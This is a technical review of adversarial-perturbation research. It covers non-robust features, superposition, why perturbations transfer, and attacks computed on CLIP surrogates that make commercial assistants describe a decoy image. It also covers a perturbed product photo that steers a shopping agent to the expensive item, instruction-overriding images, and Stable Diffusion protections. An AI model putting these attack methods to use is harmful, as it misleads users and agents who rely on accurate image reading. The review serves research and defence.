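Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, asked whether every adversarial perturbation contains useful patterns. He searched for changes that made one network choose a wrong category while ten others, trained from different starting weights, kept the correct one:

minimise L(attacked network, wrong category) + average of L(other networks, correct category)

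With a budget of 8/255, ordinary PGD succeeded on the attacked network 99.6% of the time, and 52.1% of its perturbations made a newly trained network predict the same wrong category. Nakkiran's perturbations succeeded on the attacked network 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% transferred. Perturbations that succeed about equally often on one network can therefore differ greatly in how often they transfer to another.

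Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed relabelling. A network trained on the ordinary PGD pictures classified 23.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly. One trained on his pictures classified 2.5% correctly and gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time, so it had learned what the pictures visibly showed. Ilyas and colleagues took this as support for their account, because perturbations that don't transfer between networks also don't teach a new network to classify ordinary pictures. They reported that the new data point lay on the trend line from their five architectures. However, Nakkiran's search rewarded changes that kept the other ten networks confident of the correct category, so it may have strengthened that category's patterns as well as leaving out those of the wrong one.

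Nakkiran also built a task in which he argued that no non-robust features exist. Each picture is all black or all white, with slight noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A ResNet-18 was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test picture. Overfitting can therefore make a network fragile even without non-robust features in the data. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, and said they had never meant that useful features were the only cause of fragility.

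Nakkiran pointed out that someone could use the relabelling result to spoil training data by leaving the labels correct and perturbing every picture towards the next category. The network would then learn to associate each label with the next category's faint patterns, and by the symmetry of the experiment it should give the wrong, shifted label to 43.7% of ordinary pictures. This assumes that the person can alter the whole training set.

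### Patterns that help only one way of training

All these networks learned from labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared this supervised training with three methods that need no labels. In contrastive training, a network learns to give two altered copies of the same picture similar internal representations. In masked training it learns to fill in hidden patches, and in diffusion training it learns to remove noise. Li and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal features to measure what it had learned.

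They isolated the non-robust features with another of Ilyas and colleagues' methods, which keeps the correct labels. It slightly changes an unrelated picture until a supervised network's internal representation of it is close to its representation of, say, a cat picture, and then labels the changed picture "cat". Ilyas and colleagues had reached 87.7% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures by training on such data. If the method uses an adversarially trained network and doesn't limit the change, it produces pictures that contain mostly robust features.

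On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, supervised training on the non-robust pictures achieved 65% of its accuracy on ordinary ones. The corresponding figures were 14% for diffusion training and 7% for contrastive training. With the robust pictures, the figures were 88%, 86% and 78% respectively. Non-robust features from the other methods were just as specialised. On CIFAR-10, where chance accuracy is 10%, those extracted from a contrastive network gave 60% accuracy in contrastive training, 19% in supervised training and 10% to 14% in the other two methods. Those from a diffusion model gave 31% in diffusion training and 14% to 18% in the other methods.

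Perturbations followed the same pattern. With a budget of 4/255, they transferred well between three supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when both were ResNets. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training. Ilyas and colleagues' argument still holds in a narrower form, in which two models need a similar training task as well as similar data to learn the same faint patterns. A classifier is therefore a doubtful surrogate for an image generator, even if both learned from the same pictures.

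The method used to search for perturbations may explain part of the gap. When Li and colleagues computed perturbations with the full contrastive loss, classification accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler search, which pushed a picture's representation away from its original position, lowered accuracy to 33.2%.

### Surrogates with a little robustness

Even networks trained in the same way share fewer features than the argument suggests. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test images so that only the features used by one network remained informative, then gave them to a second, normally trained network. The second network classified 58% of the images correctly when the first was also trained normally, 80% when the first was adversarially trained against very small changes, and 56% when it was adversarially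 trained against much larger ones. Slight robustness seems to favour features that other networks also use.

They also found signs that faint patterns are often parts of things people can see, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Networks trained on randomly relabelled pictures, and so mostly on non-robust features, correctly classified 21% to 23% of test pictures that contained mainly robust features. Networks trained with fixed relabelling, which excludes leakage, correctly classified only 11% to 14%, barely above chance.

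In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), the same researchers tested how this affects transfer. They computed targeted perturbations with a budget of 16/255 on surrogate ResNet-50s that had received different amounts of adversarial training. The table gives the share of perturbations that made each target model output the intended label. ViT is a vision transformer, and CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions.

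| Length of change the surrogate was trained to resist | VGG-16 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A length of 0.1, spread over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, averages less than a tenth of one colour step per value, yet it made targeted transfer to ViT more than eight times as frequent. The result for CLIP also qualifies Li and colleagues' finding, because it shows that perturbations made on a supervised surrogate can transfer to a model trained on a different task if the surrogate is slightly robust and the perturbation budget is large. CLIP's captions name many of the same objects as ImageNet's labels, however, so the two tasks may be more similar than they look.

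To find out why, Springer and colleagues altered one picture until the surrogate represented it like another, then checked whether the target also represented the two alike. With ViT as the target, the cosine similarity between the two representations was 0.07 for an ordinary surrogate, about 0.21 for a slightly robust one, and 0.09 for the most robust one. They infer that ordinary networks share only a few, very fragile features. A slightly robust network uses features that many networks share, while a very robust one uses too few of the fragile features that ordinary targets depend on. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) explains a surrogate's quality by the smoothness of its loss and the similarity of its gradients to the target's, which are much the same factors as in Demontis and colleagues' formula.

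### Too many features for the space

Non-robust features are an explanation in terms of the data. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, looked inside the network instead. Inside a network, a picture becomes a list of numbers h, and many researchers model each feature as a direction v in the space of such lists. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ, then

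h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

To read off feature j, the network measures how far h extends along vⱼ. For directions of length 1, the reading is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ) over all other features i

The sum is interference. It is zero if all directions are perpendicular, but a list of d numbers has room for only d perpendicular directions. Storing more than d features, which researchers call superposition, forces some of them to overlap. This is common in practice, and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet, for example, distinguishes 1,000 categories using 512 numbers. The interference usually does little harm because an ordinary picture contains only a few features at once.

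Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the danger. Let the directions be v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (−0.6, 0.8), and let the network choose the category with the highest reading. A picture contains the features with strengths 1, 0.5 and 0. The readings are 1, 0.5 and −0.2, so the network correctly chooses category 1. Now a perturbation raises the strength of feature 3 to 0.4:

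- reading 1 = 1 + 0.4 × (−0.6) = 0.76
- reading 2 = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.82
- reading 3 = −0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.20

The network switches to category 2, although feature 1 is still the strongest and feature 2 hasn't changed. In three dimensions with perpendicular directions, the readings would be 1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the answer would stay the same.

The perturbation also works on any network whose three directions are a rotated copy of these, because rotation leaves the overlaps unchanged. If another network has v₃ = (0.8, −0.6) instead, the readings for categories 1 and 2 become 1.32 and 0.26, and the perturbation makes the correct answer more secure. If the three directions are evenly spaced at 120 degrees, every overlap is −0.5, so feature 3 lowers the other two readings by 0.2 each and can't change which is higher. Whether a perturbation works and transfers therefore depends on how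 the directions are arranged as well as how crowded they are.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this on small networks trained to identify which of seven categories had the most evidence in an input, using only two internal numbers. When the evidence for different categories was independent in the training data, the arrangement of category directions varied between training runs, and 5% of perturbations transferred. When categories tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When all seven occurred together in a fixed circular pattern, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Networks with as many internal numbers as categories learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 adversarial attacks on them succeeded.

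The evidence from photographs is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and compressed the last representation to between 2 and 10 numbers. A perturbation that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse", as the overlaps predicted. Across many perturbations, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with 2 numbers, but the compression had cut accuracy to 59%. With 10 numbers, one per category, accuracy was 89% and the correlation only 0.16, though perturbations still fooled the network. Separately trained networks learned similar arrangements, which transfer requires, but the transfer rates were measured on the artificial task.

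### Where the two accounts disagree

The two explanations differ in what a perturbation contains. If it imitates real patterns of the wrong category, a new network can learn from it, but if it works through interference, the network may learn nothing useful. In the example with three features, a network trained on the altered picture under label 2 might learn to associate feature 3 with category 2, which wouldn't help it classify ordinary pictures. The relabelling experiment is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than for interference, unless the wrong labels led the new network to copy the old one's arrangement of features.

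The accounts also differ on what should happen if a network gets more capacity while the data stays the same. Extra capacity wouldn't strengthen a faint pattern in the data. But if interference is the cause, the same feature can be fragile in a network with less capacity and robust in one with more. Stevinson and colleagues found this in an artificial task, but they note that it shows only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) changed the amount of superposition in toy models and found that robustness changed with it. In real models, they have evidence only for the reverse effect, that increasing robustness reduces superposition.

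Much of the remaining evidence fits both accounts. Networks trained on similar data could share faint patterns, arrangements of features, or both, and a different training task could change either. The effect of adversarial training also fits both accounts. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines them by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space. In its experiments, adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary models, and the dropped features had caused more interference on average than the remaining ones.

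## Small changes that mislead commercial AI assistants

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their AI assistants, so nobody outside these companies can compute a perturbation on GPT, Claude or Gemini directly. Researchers have nevertheless misled all three with perturbations computed on surrogate models that anyone can download, mainly CLIP. Liu and colleagues fooled a commercial labelling service in the same way in 2016. An assistant answers in sentences, so researchers can try to make it fully describe a different picture instead of just giving a wrong label.

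### How CLIP represents a picture

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI released in 2021, has two encoders. One turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. The cosine similarity between two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

During training, the program takes a batch of pictures with their captions and adjusts both encoders so that each picture's features are closer to those of its own caption than to those of the others. If s(i, j) is the similarity between picture i and caption j, the loss for picture i is

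−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / the sum of exp(s(i, j)/τ) over all captions j ]

where τ is a small number that magnifies differences. Suppose there are two captions, τ is 0.1, and the picture's similarity is 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with the other. The fraction in the brackets is then 0.73. If training raises the first similarity to 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.95 and the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.05.

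Training on a very large number of image-caption pairs makes the features reflect what captions mention, so two photographs of buses get similar features even if few of their pixels match. Stable Diffusion's encoder must instead keep enough detail in its latent for the decoder to restore the picture.

Most assistants that accept pictures also start with an encoder, according to *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026). (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, is a language model that also takes pictures.) The encoder produces features for the patches of the picture, another component converts those features into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. Many of these systems use CLIP's encoder, but the companies behind the leading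 assistants don't say which encoder theirs use.

The attack needs a second picture, the decoy, whose description the assistant should give. If x is the original photograph, x′ the decoy and f CLIP's picture encoder, the search is

maximise cos( f(x + δ), f(x′) ) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

An altered photograph of a cat might still look like a cat to a person while its CLIP features resemble those of a bus. If the assistant's encoder responds to the change as CLIP does, the language model receives features close to those of a bus and describes a bus. Targeted attacks like this almost never transferred between ImageNet classifiers when Liu and colleagues used one surrogate, so the recent studies attack several surrogates at once.

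### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used three versions of CLIP to compute perturbations for 100 photographs. With a budget of 16/255, the perturbations succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and 94% of the time on o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The best of four earlier methods had reached 42% on GPT-4o. Success rates were much lower on Anthropic's models, at 29% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

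The rates depended heavily on the budget:

| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

Later studies kept the budget of 16/255, which is four times the 4/255 that some cloaks use.

Jia and colleagues tested a stronger method in August 2026 on five recent models, with 1,000 pairs of photographs and decoys for each. They added two encoders of other kinds to the three versions of CLIP. Their perturbations succeeded in 81.2% of cases on Gemini 3.7 Flash, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, and 55.7%, 59.6% and 61.4% on the three GPT-5.6 models. The average was 66.7%, while the best earlier method they tried averaged 45.2% on the same models.

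The drop from 95% to 66.7% doesn't measure how much assistants have improved, because the method, the models and the definition of success all changed. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. They reran the method of Li and colleagues on several generations of assistant under one definition of success. The method's success rate fell from 68.1% on GPT-4o to 23.0% on GPT-5.4, but rose from 44.2% on Claude 4.6 to 52.7% on Claude 4.7. Wang and colleagues' own method succeeded in 60.8% of cases on GPT-5.4, so much of that model's added resistance was specific to Li and colleagues' method.

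Success rates measured on small samples can also be misleading. Jia and colleagues tested six commercial models from earlier in 2026 and measured an average success rate of 75.0% with 1,000 pairs but 85.5% with 100. Li and colleagues based their figures on 100 photographs.

Reasoning before answering gives little protection. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested three assistants with their reasoning modes on and off. The attack success rates with reasoning on and off, respectively, were 46.1% and 44.5% on GPT-5.4, 74.0% and 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6, and 51.0% and 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash. They suggest that the perturbation corrupts the features before reasoning starts, leaving the model no information with which to correct them.

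Processing the picture before it reaches the model helps more. Jia and colleagues tested six purification methods on the older commercial models, using 100 pairs. JPEG compression lowered the attack's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the most effective method, a trained network, lowered it to 58.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute their own perturbations' survival to coarse structure in the picture, which compression and noise removal disturb less than fine detail.

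### What counts as describing the wrong picture

In each study, the assistant captions both the perturbed photograph and the decoy, and a second language model scores their similarity from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues counted any score above 0.3 as a success, while the studies from 2026 required about 0.5. These rates can therefore include captions that only partly match the decoy's.

Wang and colleagues printed their instructions to this judge. A score between 0.3 and 0.5 means the captions share a general theme but describe different things. A score between 0.5 and 0.7 means they have the same subject but differ in perspective or leave out details. A score of 0.8 or higher requires them to be highly related, and a score of 1 means they are nearly identical in meaning. Wang and colleagues also told the judge to ignore differences in phrasing and minor details. On this scale, a threshold of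 0.3 would count some captions that don't name the decoy's subject.

They then recalculated their success rates with stricter thresholds:

| Minimum score | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.5% | 60.8% | 70.2% | 76.5% |
| 0.6 | 81.4% | 40.8% | 50.5% | 60.0% |
| 0.7 | 73.7% | 31.8% | 41.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 54.3% | 17.7% | 25.5% | 30.7% |
| 0.9 | 20.6% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 9.5% |

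On GPT-5.4, about half of the successes at a threshold of 0.5 no longer count at 0.7, and only one in twenty still counts at 0.9. The 0.9 threshold may be too strict, since two accurate captions of the same picture can also differ. The 0.7 threshold seems a better guide to how often an assistant describes the decoy's content, and at that threshold the success rates for the newer models are between a third and a half.

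A different test by Li and colleagues gave a similar result. They labelled each decoy with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and had GPT-4o check which ones the assistant's description matched. When the assistant being tested was GPT-4o itself, 82% of descriptions matched at least one keyword and 54% matched more than half, but only 13% matched all of them.

Chance explains almost none of this success. One of the older methods that Jia and colleagues ran for comparison used the same budget and surrogates but succeeded in only about 0.1% of cases on six commercial assistants, so a poorly aimed change of this size hardly ever leads an assistant to the decoy. Untargeted damage would be harder to interpret, because an assistant might describe any noisy photograph vaguely. Li and colleagues found that when earlier attacks failed, between 6% and 76% of the answers, depending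 on the method and the assistant, called the picture "blurry", "abstract" or something similar.

The changes are also visible. The photographs that Wang and colleagues perturbed had an average PSNR of 28.2 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 10 steps out of 255 per colour value.

### Which encoders the perturbations reach

Transfer to commercial assistants depends on the choice of surrogate models. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their three versions of CLIP with a single one, the attack's success rate fell from 44.5% to 6% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 14% on Gemini 3 Flash. One version of CLIP evidently has many quirks that the commercial encoders lack.

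Li and colleagues also found that, of the variants they compared, the one that brought a photograph's features closest to the decoy's on the surrogates succeeded least often on the assistants. Perturbations from failed attacks tended to look like evenly spread noise, without recognisable details of the decoy. A high similarity score on the surrogate can therefore come from exploiting peculiarities of that model, and a perturbation that contains traces of the decoy's appearance is more likely to work on other models. If so, part of the attacks' success may come from features that are faintly visible to people, like the texture of a dog's nose in Springer and colleagues' experiments.

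Since nobody outside the companies knows which encoders the commercial assistants use, tests on open encoders have to show how far a perturbation travels from CLIP. Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, studied software agents that shop on a user's behalf. They perturbed the photograph of an expensive product so that an agent with instructions to buy the cheapest item would choose the expensive one. In what they call a preliminary probe, they changed the encoder:

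| Encoder | Agent chose the expensive item |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 82% |
| EVA-CLIP | 52% |
| SigLIP | 45% |
| InternViT | 39% |

EVA-CLIP is a relative of CLIP. SigLIP also learns from pictures and captions but uses a different loss function. The order is consistent with transfer depending on resemblance to CLIP, but three alternatives are too few to establish a trend. The figure for CLIP also equals the rate that Qian and Kang report for their white-box attack, so some of the drop may be what ordinarily happens when an attack moves from its surrogate to any other model. They say these values are only indicative.

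A broader test suggests that an assistant can be vulnerable even if it doesn't use CLIP's encoder. Yuan and colleagues used only versions of CLIP as surrogates and attacked six open assistants whose encoders came from several families, including SigLIP and AIMv2. The attack's success rate was between 57.3% and 87.1% on five of them and 28.0% on the sixth, Google's Gemma 3. The Gemma 3 figure probably overstates the transfer, because four older methods that almost always failed on the other assistants succeeded 9% to 16% of the time on Gemma 3. Its captions seem to score higher whatever the perturbation.

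### Two networks with the same answers and different insides

Other research seemed to show the opposite. In 2024, two groups found that images built to override a model's instructions worked on the open models they were made for but mostly failed on others. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) set out to explain why these images failed to transfer even though perturbations had transferred so well between classifiers. They distinguish perturbing the input, such as a picture's pixels, from directly perturbing a network's internal representation.

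Their argument uses two networks. The first turns a picture x into a list of numbers φ(x), its representation, and multiplies this list by weights w to get its output:

output = w · φ(x)

The second network rotates both the representation and the weights by the same amount. This leaves their product unchanged, so the two networks give the same output for every picture.

In a two-dimensional example, the first network represents a picture as (2, 1) and has weights (3, 4), so its output is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Rotating both vectors clockwise by 90 degrees gives the second network the representation (1, −2) and the weights (4, −3), so its output is 4 × 1 + (−3) × (−2) = 10 as well.

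The two networks agree on every picture, but a perturbation added directly to the representation can affect them differently. Their lists of weights are at right angles, as in the earlier example with linear models, so the perturbation of length 0.1 that most damages the first network, (0.06, 0.08), raises its output by 0.50 and has no effect on the second.

By contrast, every change to the pixels transfers completely between these two networks. Suppose a change moves the first network's representation from (2, 1) to (2.06, 1.08), the same shift as before. The second network computes its own representation from the altered picture and gets the rotated version, (1.08, −2.06). Its output is 4 × 1.08 + 3 × 2.06 = 10.5, the same as the first network's.

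For perturbations added to the representation, Gupta and colleagues define a transfer ratio R, the damage to the second network divided by the damage to the first. If the perturbation points along the first network's weights, then

R = cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two networks' weights. Demontis and colleagues' formula has the same cosine, but there the angle is between two gradients with respect to the picture. Here the pictures' gradients are identical, and only the internal coordinates differ.

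Suppose the rotation is random and the representation has H numbers. The second network's weights then point in a random direction, and R behaves like one coordinate of a random list of length 1. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, so each has an average square of 1/H. R is as likely to be negative as positive, which means that half of these perturbations push the second network the other way. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is close to

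√( 2 / (πH) )

For a representation of 1,024 numbers, this is √(2/3,217), or about 0.025, so the second network's output shifts on average by only a fortieth as much as the first's. Gupta and colleagues also give an upper limit for the chance of larger values. With 1,024 numbers, the chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over is at most 1.2%.

They compared perturbing pixels with perturbing internal representations on ten ResNet-18 classifiers, which had the same design but different random starting weights and were all about 95% accurate on CIFAR-10. For 20 pictures from one category, they computed a single perturbation meant to make a network assign all of them to another category. Perturbations added to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks that hadn't been used to compute them. Perturbations added to the representation at one of four layers succeeded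 on the networks used to compute them but rarely on others. Computing them with up to seven networks didn't improve transfer, and neither did making them larger. Perturbations at the first of the four layers sometimes transferred a little, perhaps because separately trained networks still resemble each other at that stage.

The perturbations in this test were large. The smallest limit was 0.25, a quarter of the full scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The test therefore supports the distinction but does not show how well a faint change to a photograph would transfer. The attack it tested also requires access to a network's internals.

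### Why imitating a decoy can still transfer

Gupta and colleagues explain the failed transfers of 2024 by arguing that only text is really an input to the language model, while a picture arrives as numbers from another network and acts like a perturbation of the language model's representations. When they compared open assistants, no two represented the same pictures alike after the component that converts image features for the language model. However, images built to override instructions did transfer between models whose representations were closely enough aligned.

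This account doesn't fit the evidence from commercial assistants if it is taken as a rule about all pictures, because it would then predict that CLIP-based perturbations fail too. The derivation doesn't require such a rule. Both kinds of attack change pixels, and every assistant computes its own representation from those pixels. Two assistants that computed the same function would be misled by the same pictures, however differently they arranged their internal numbers. A rotation alone therefore can't explain why an image overrides one assistant's instructions and leaves another unaffected.

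The two findings may be compatible if each attack requires a different kind of alignment. This is an inference from the derivation, and these researchers did not measure it on commercial models. Rotation leaves the angle between two lists unchanged. If the first network represents the decoy as (1, 2) and the photograph as (2, 1), their cosine similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. In the second network, the lists are (2, −1) and (1, −2), and the similarity is again 0.8. A perturbation that moves a photograph's features close to the decoy's in CLIP would therefore also do so in any rotated copy of CLIP. The assistant's language model has learned to interpret its own encoder's coordinates, so it would describe the decoy. This attack requires the same pictures to be similar in both encoders, even if the numbers representing them differ.

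An image built to override instructions doesn't imitate a decoy, so the features that produce the desired output in one language model may not resemble those of any ordinary picture. Developers train assistants to describe ordinary pictures, so there is much more reason to expect different assistants to respond alike to the features of a bus than to features that no normal photograph produces.

Gupta and colleagues have some evidence that language models can arrange texts similarly while using different coordinates. They compared the representations of several models with two measures. Cosine similarity directly compares two models' representations of the same text, and it falls when one model's coordinates are rotated. Centered kernel alignment compares how the texts are arranged relative to one another, and rotation doesn't affect it. For independently developed models, cosine similarity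 was below 0.05, but centered kernel alignment ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99. Perturbations of the representations mostly failed to transfer between these models. Between 13 versions of a single model that differed only in their fine-tuning, cosine similarity was above 0.9 and many perturbations transferred at full strength.

These measurements concern text, and Gupta and colleagues caution that real networks differ by more than a rotation and that alignment may be only one of several conditions that allow transfer. Qian and Kang found lower rates on encoders other than CLIP, which fits the idea that agreement between encoders about which pictures are similar matters, but they didn't measure that agreement. Researchers could measure it for open encoders and check whether it predicts transfer. Only the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini have the access needed to test this on those models.

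## Stable Diffusion and the encoder its versions share

Stable Diffusion's weights are public, unlike those of the commercial assistants, and some of its versions share an encoder, so anyone can test whether perturbations transfer because the encoders match. If a perturbation works mainly by distorting the latent, it should transfer to versions with the same encoder and fail on one with a new encoder. Measurements since 2023 mostly fit this prediction, although researchers disagree about whether the encoder or the denoiser is more vulnerable.

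### Four protections from 2023

In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023), Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues introduced PhotoGuard, which is meant to stop strangers from editing someone's photo convincingly. Its simpler version attacks only the encoder. If E(x) is the latent of the photo x, and y is a target picture such as a plain grey one, the search is

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖² over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

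The denoiser then receives something close to the latent of a grey picture and has little of the photo to work from. It still follows the prompt, however. When Salman and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion to turn a photo of two men at a tennis match into a wedding photo, the men still wore wedding suits, though the result had visible flaws. PhotoGuard's second version treats the whole editing process as one function f and tries to make the final picture resemble the target:

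minimise ‖f(x + δ) − y‖² over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

This also removed the wedding suits, but it needed so much memory that the researchers could compute gradients through only a few of the denoising steps.

They tested both versions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a budget of 16/255, comparing 60 edits of protected photos with the same edits of the originals. The FID was 131 for the encoder version and 168 for the full version, but random noise of the same size alone gave 83. FID is unreliable with so few pictures, but PSNR gives the same order, at 14.9 decibels for the encoder version, 13.6 for the full version and 19.2 for noise. Both versions therefore did clearly more damage than noise.

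AdvDM, which Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) presented in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, is aimed at people who imitate an artist's paintings. It tries to turn a painting into a picture that the model considers improbable. That probability is impractical to compute, so AdvDM raises the denoiser's training loss instead:

maximise the average of ‖n̂(z(t), t) − n‖² over noise levels t and random noise n

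Here n̂ is the denoiser's prediction of the noise n, and z(t) is the latent E(x + δ) mixed with noise at level t. Averaging over all possible noise is impossible, so each round of the search uses a fresh sample.

Liang and colleagues tested AdvDM against textual inversion, which learns only a new word from a few pictures and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They used one of Rombach and colleagues' latent diffusion models. With a budget of 8/255, the FID between generated and original pictures of aeroplanes rose from 39 to 170. In a smaller test, a budget of 2/255 left the FID almost unchanged at 54, while 4/255 raised it to 117 and 8/255 to 186.

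Two members of that team, Liang and Wu (2023), combined both aims in *Mist*:

maximise w × (the denoiser's average error) − ‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖

The number w sets the balance between the two terms. Van Gogh paintings were protected with a budget of 17/255. Stable Diffusion was then trained on them and generated 50 pictures for each case. The table gives the precision, which is roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble the originals, so low precision means good protection.

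| Objective | Textual inversion | DreamBooth | DreamBooth after cropping and resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 90% | 88% | 88% |
| Encoder only | 4% | 26% | 58% |
| Denoiser only | 2% | 38% | 96% |
| Both, w = 1,000 | 2% | 4% | 52% |
| Both, w = 10,000 | 22% | 10% | 72% |

The denoiser objective worked best against textual inversion, which leaves the denoiser unchanged. DreamBooth retrains the denoiser, but Liang and Wu point out that it normally leaves the encoder unchanged, which would explain why the encoder objective did better there. The results don't vary consistently with w, and the researchers suspected that the two objectives partly interfere.

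Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, took the retraining into account. They wanted photos that would spoil whatever model someone fine-tuned on them:

maximise L(θ\*, x) over δ, where θ\* are the weights that fine-tuning on x + δ produces

L is the denoiser's training loss on the original photo x, so a good perturbation leaves the fine-tuned model bad at denoising the person's real appearance. Finding the best perturbation exactly would take a complete fine-tuning run for every small change to δ. Anti-DreamBooth approximates it in rounds. In each round, it briefly fine-tunes a copy of the surrogate on clean photos, adjusts the perturbations against that copy, and then fine-tunes the surrogate itself on the newly perturbed photos.

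Le and colleagues protected four photos of each of 50 people, with a typical change of nearly 5 steps out of 255, and ran DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 2.1. A face detector found no face in 63% of the generated portraits, compared with 7% when the photos were unprotected. When it did find a face, the average similarity to the real person fell from 0.63 to 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. The protection depends on covering most of a person's photos. When two of the four photos were clean, the similarity rose to 0.53.

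### How a small change grows in the latent

AdvDM's objective includes only the denoiser's error, but its perturbations also distort the latent severely. In *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) put pixels and latents on a common scale. They found that for AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist, the largest change in the latent could be ten times the largest change in the pixels. A budget of 16/255 is about 6% of the pixel range, so a change ten times as large would be roughly 60% of the range.

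A linear encoder shows where such growth can come from. Suppose one latent number is a weighted sum of the 192 colour values in an 8 by 8 patch, with half the weights +1 and half −1. If the colour values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √192, or about 3.5. Changing each colour value by 16/255, or about 0.063, moves it by about a quarter of its standard deviation.

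- If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the latent number typically moves by 0.063 × √192 = 0.87. That is also a quarter of its standard deviation, so nothing has grown.
- If each change matches the sign of its weight, the latent number moves by 0.063 × 192 = 12, or about 3.5 standard deviations. Relative to normal variation, the change has grown 14 times.

Real encoders are not linear, neighbouring pixels are far from independent, and a perturbation has to move four numbers per position at once. The example shows only that growth of about tenfold doesn't require an unusual weakness in the encoder, because condensing many values into a few is enough to produce it.

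The example also implies that random noise should disturb the latent much less. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CAT* with nine kinds of protection and two sets of portraits. Every protection moved the latents further than random noise did under the same limit of 16/255. The comparison slightly favours the protections, because the researchers drew the noise from a normal distribution and cut it off at the limit, which made its typical size only about 70% of what the limit allows.

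Xue and colleagues also encoded protected pictures and decoded them without using the denoiser. The decoded pictures had the same kinds of damage as edits of the protected pictures, such as garish colours for AdvDM and traces of the target pattern for Mist and PhotoGuard. The researchers showed this with examples but didn't measure how similar the damage was.

### Which versions have the same encoder

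*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) provides indirect but clear evidence that Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 use the same encoder. The study computed perturbations on each version, tested them on all three, and used CLIP to score how well the edited pictures matched their prompts. For perturbations aimed at the encoder, the version used to compute them made little difference to the scores. On version 2.1, perturbations computed on 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 scored 30.60, 30.65 and 30.62 respectively, and the scores on the other two versions were just as close together. Three separately trained encoders would be very unlikely to produce such similar scores.

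Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) breaks this continuity. It replaces the autoencoder (the encoder and decoder), the text encoders and the denoiser, as Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) note in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*. Its latent still has four numbers per position, which Stable Diffusion 3 increased to sixteen in 2024.

### Transfer from one version to another

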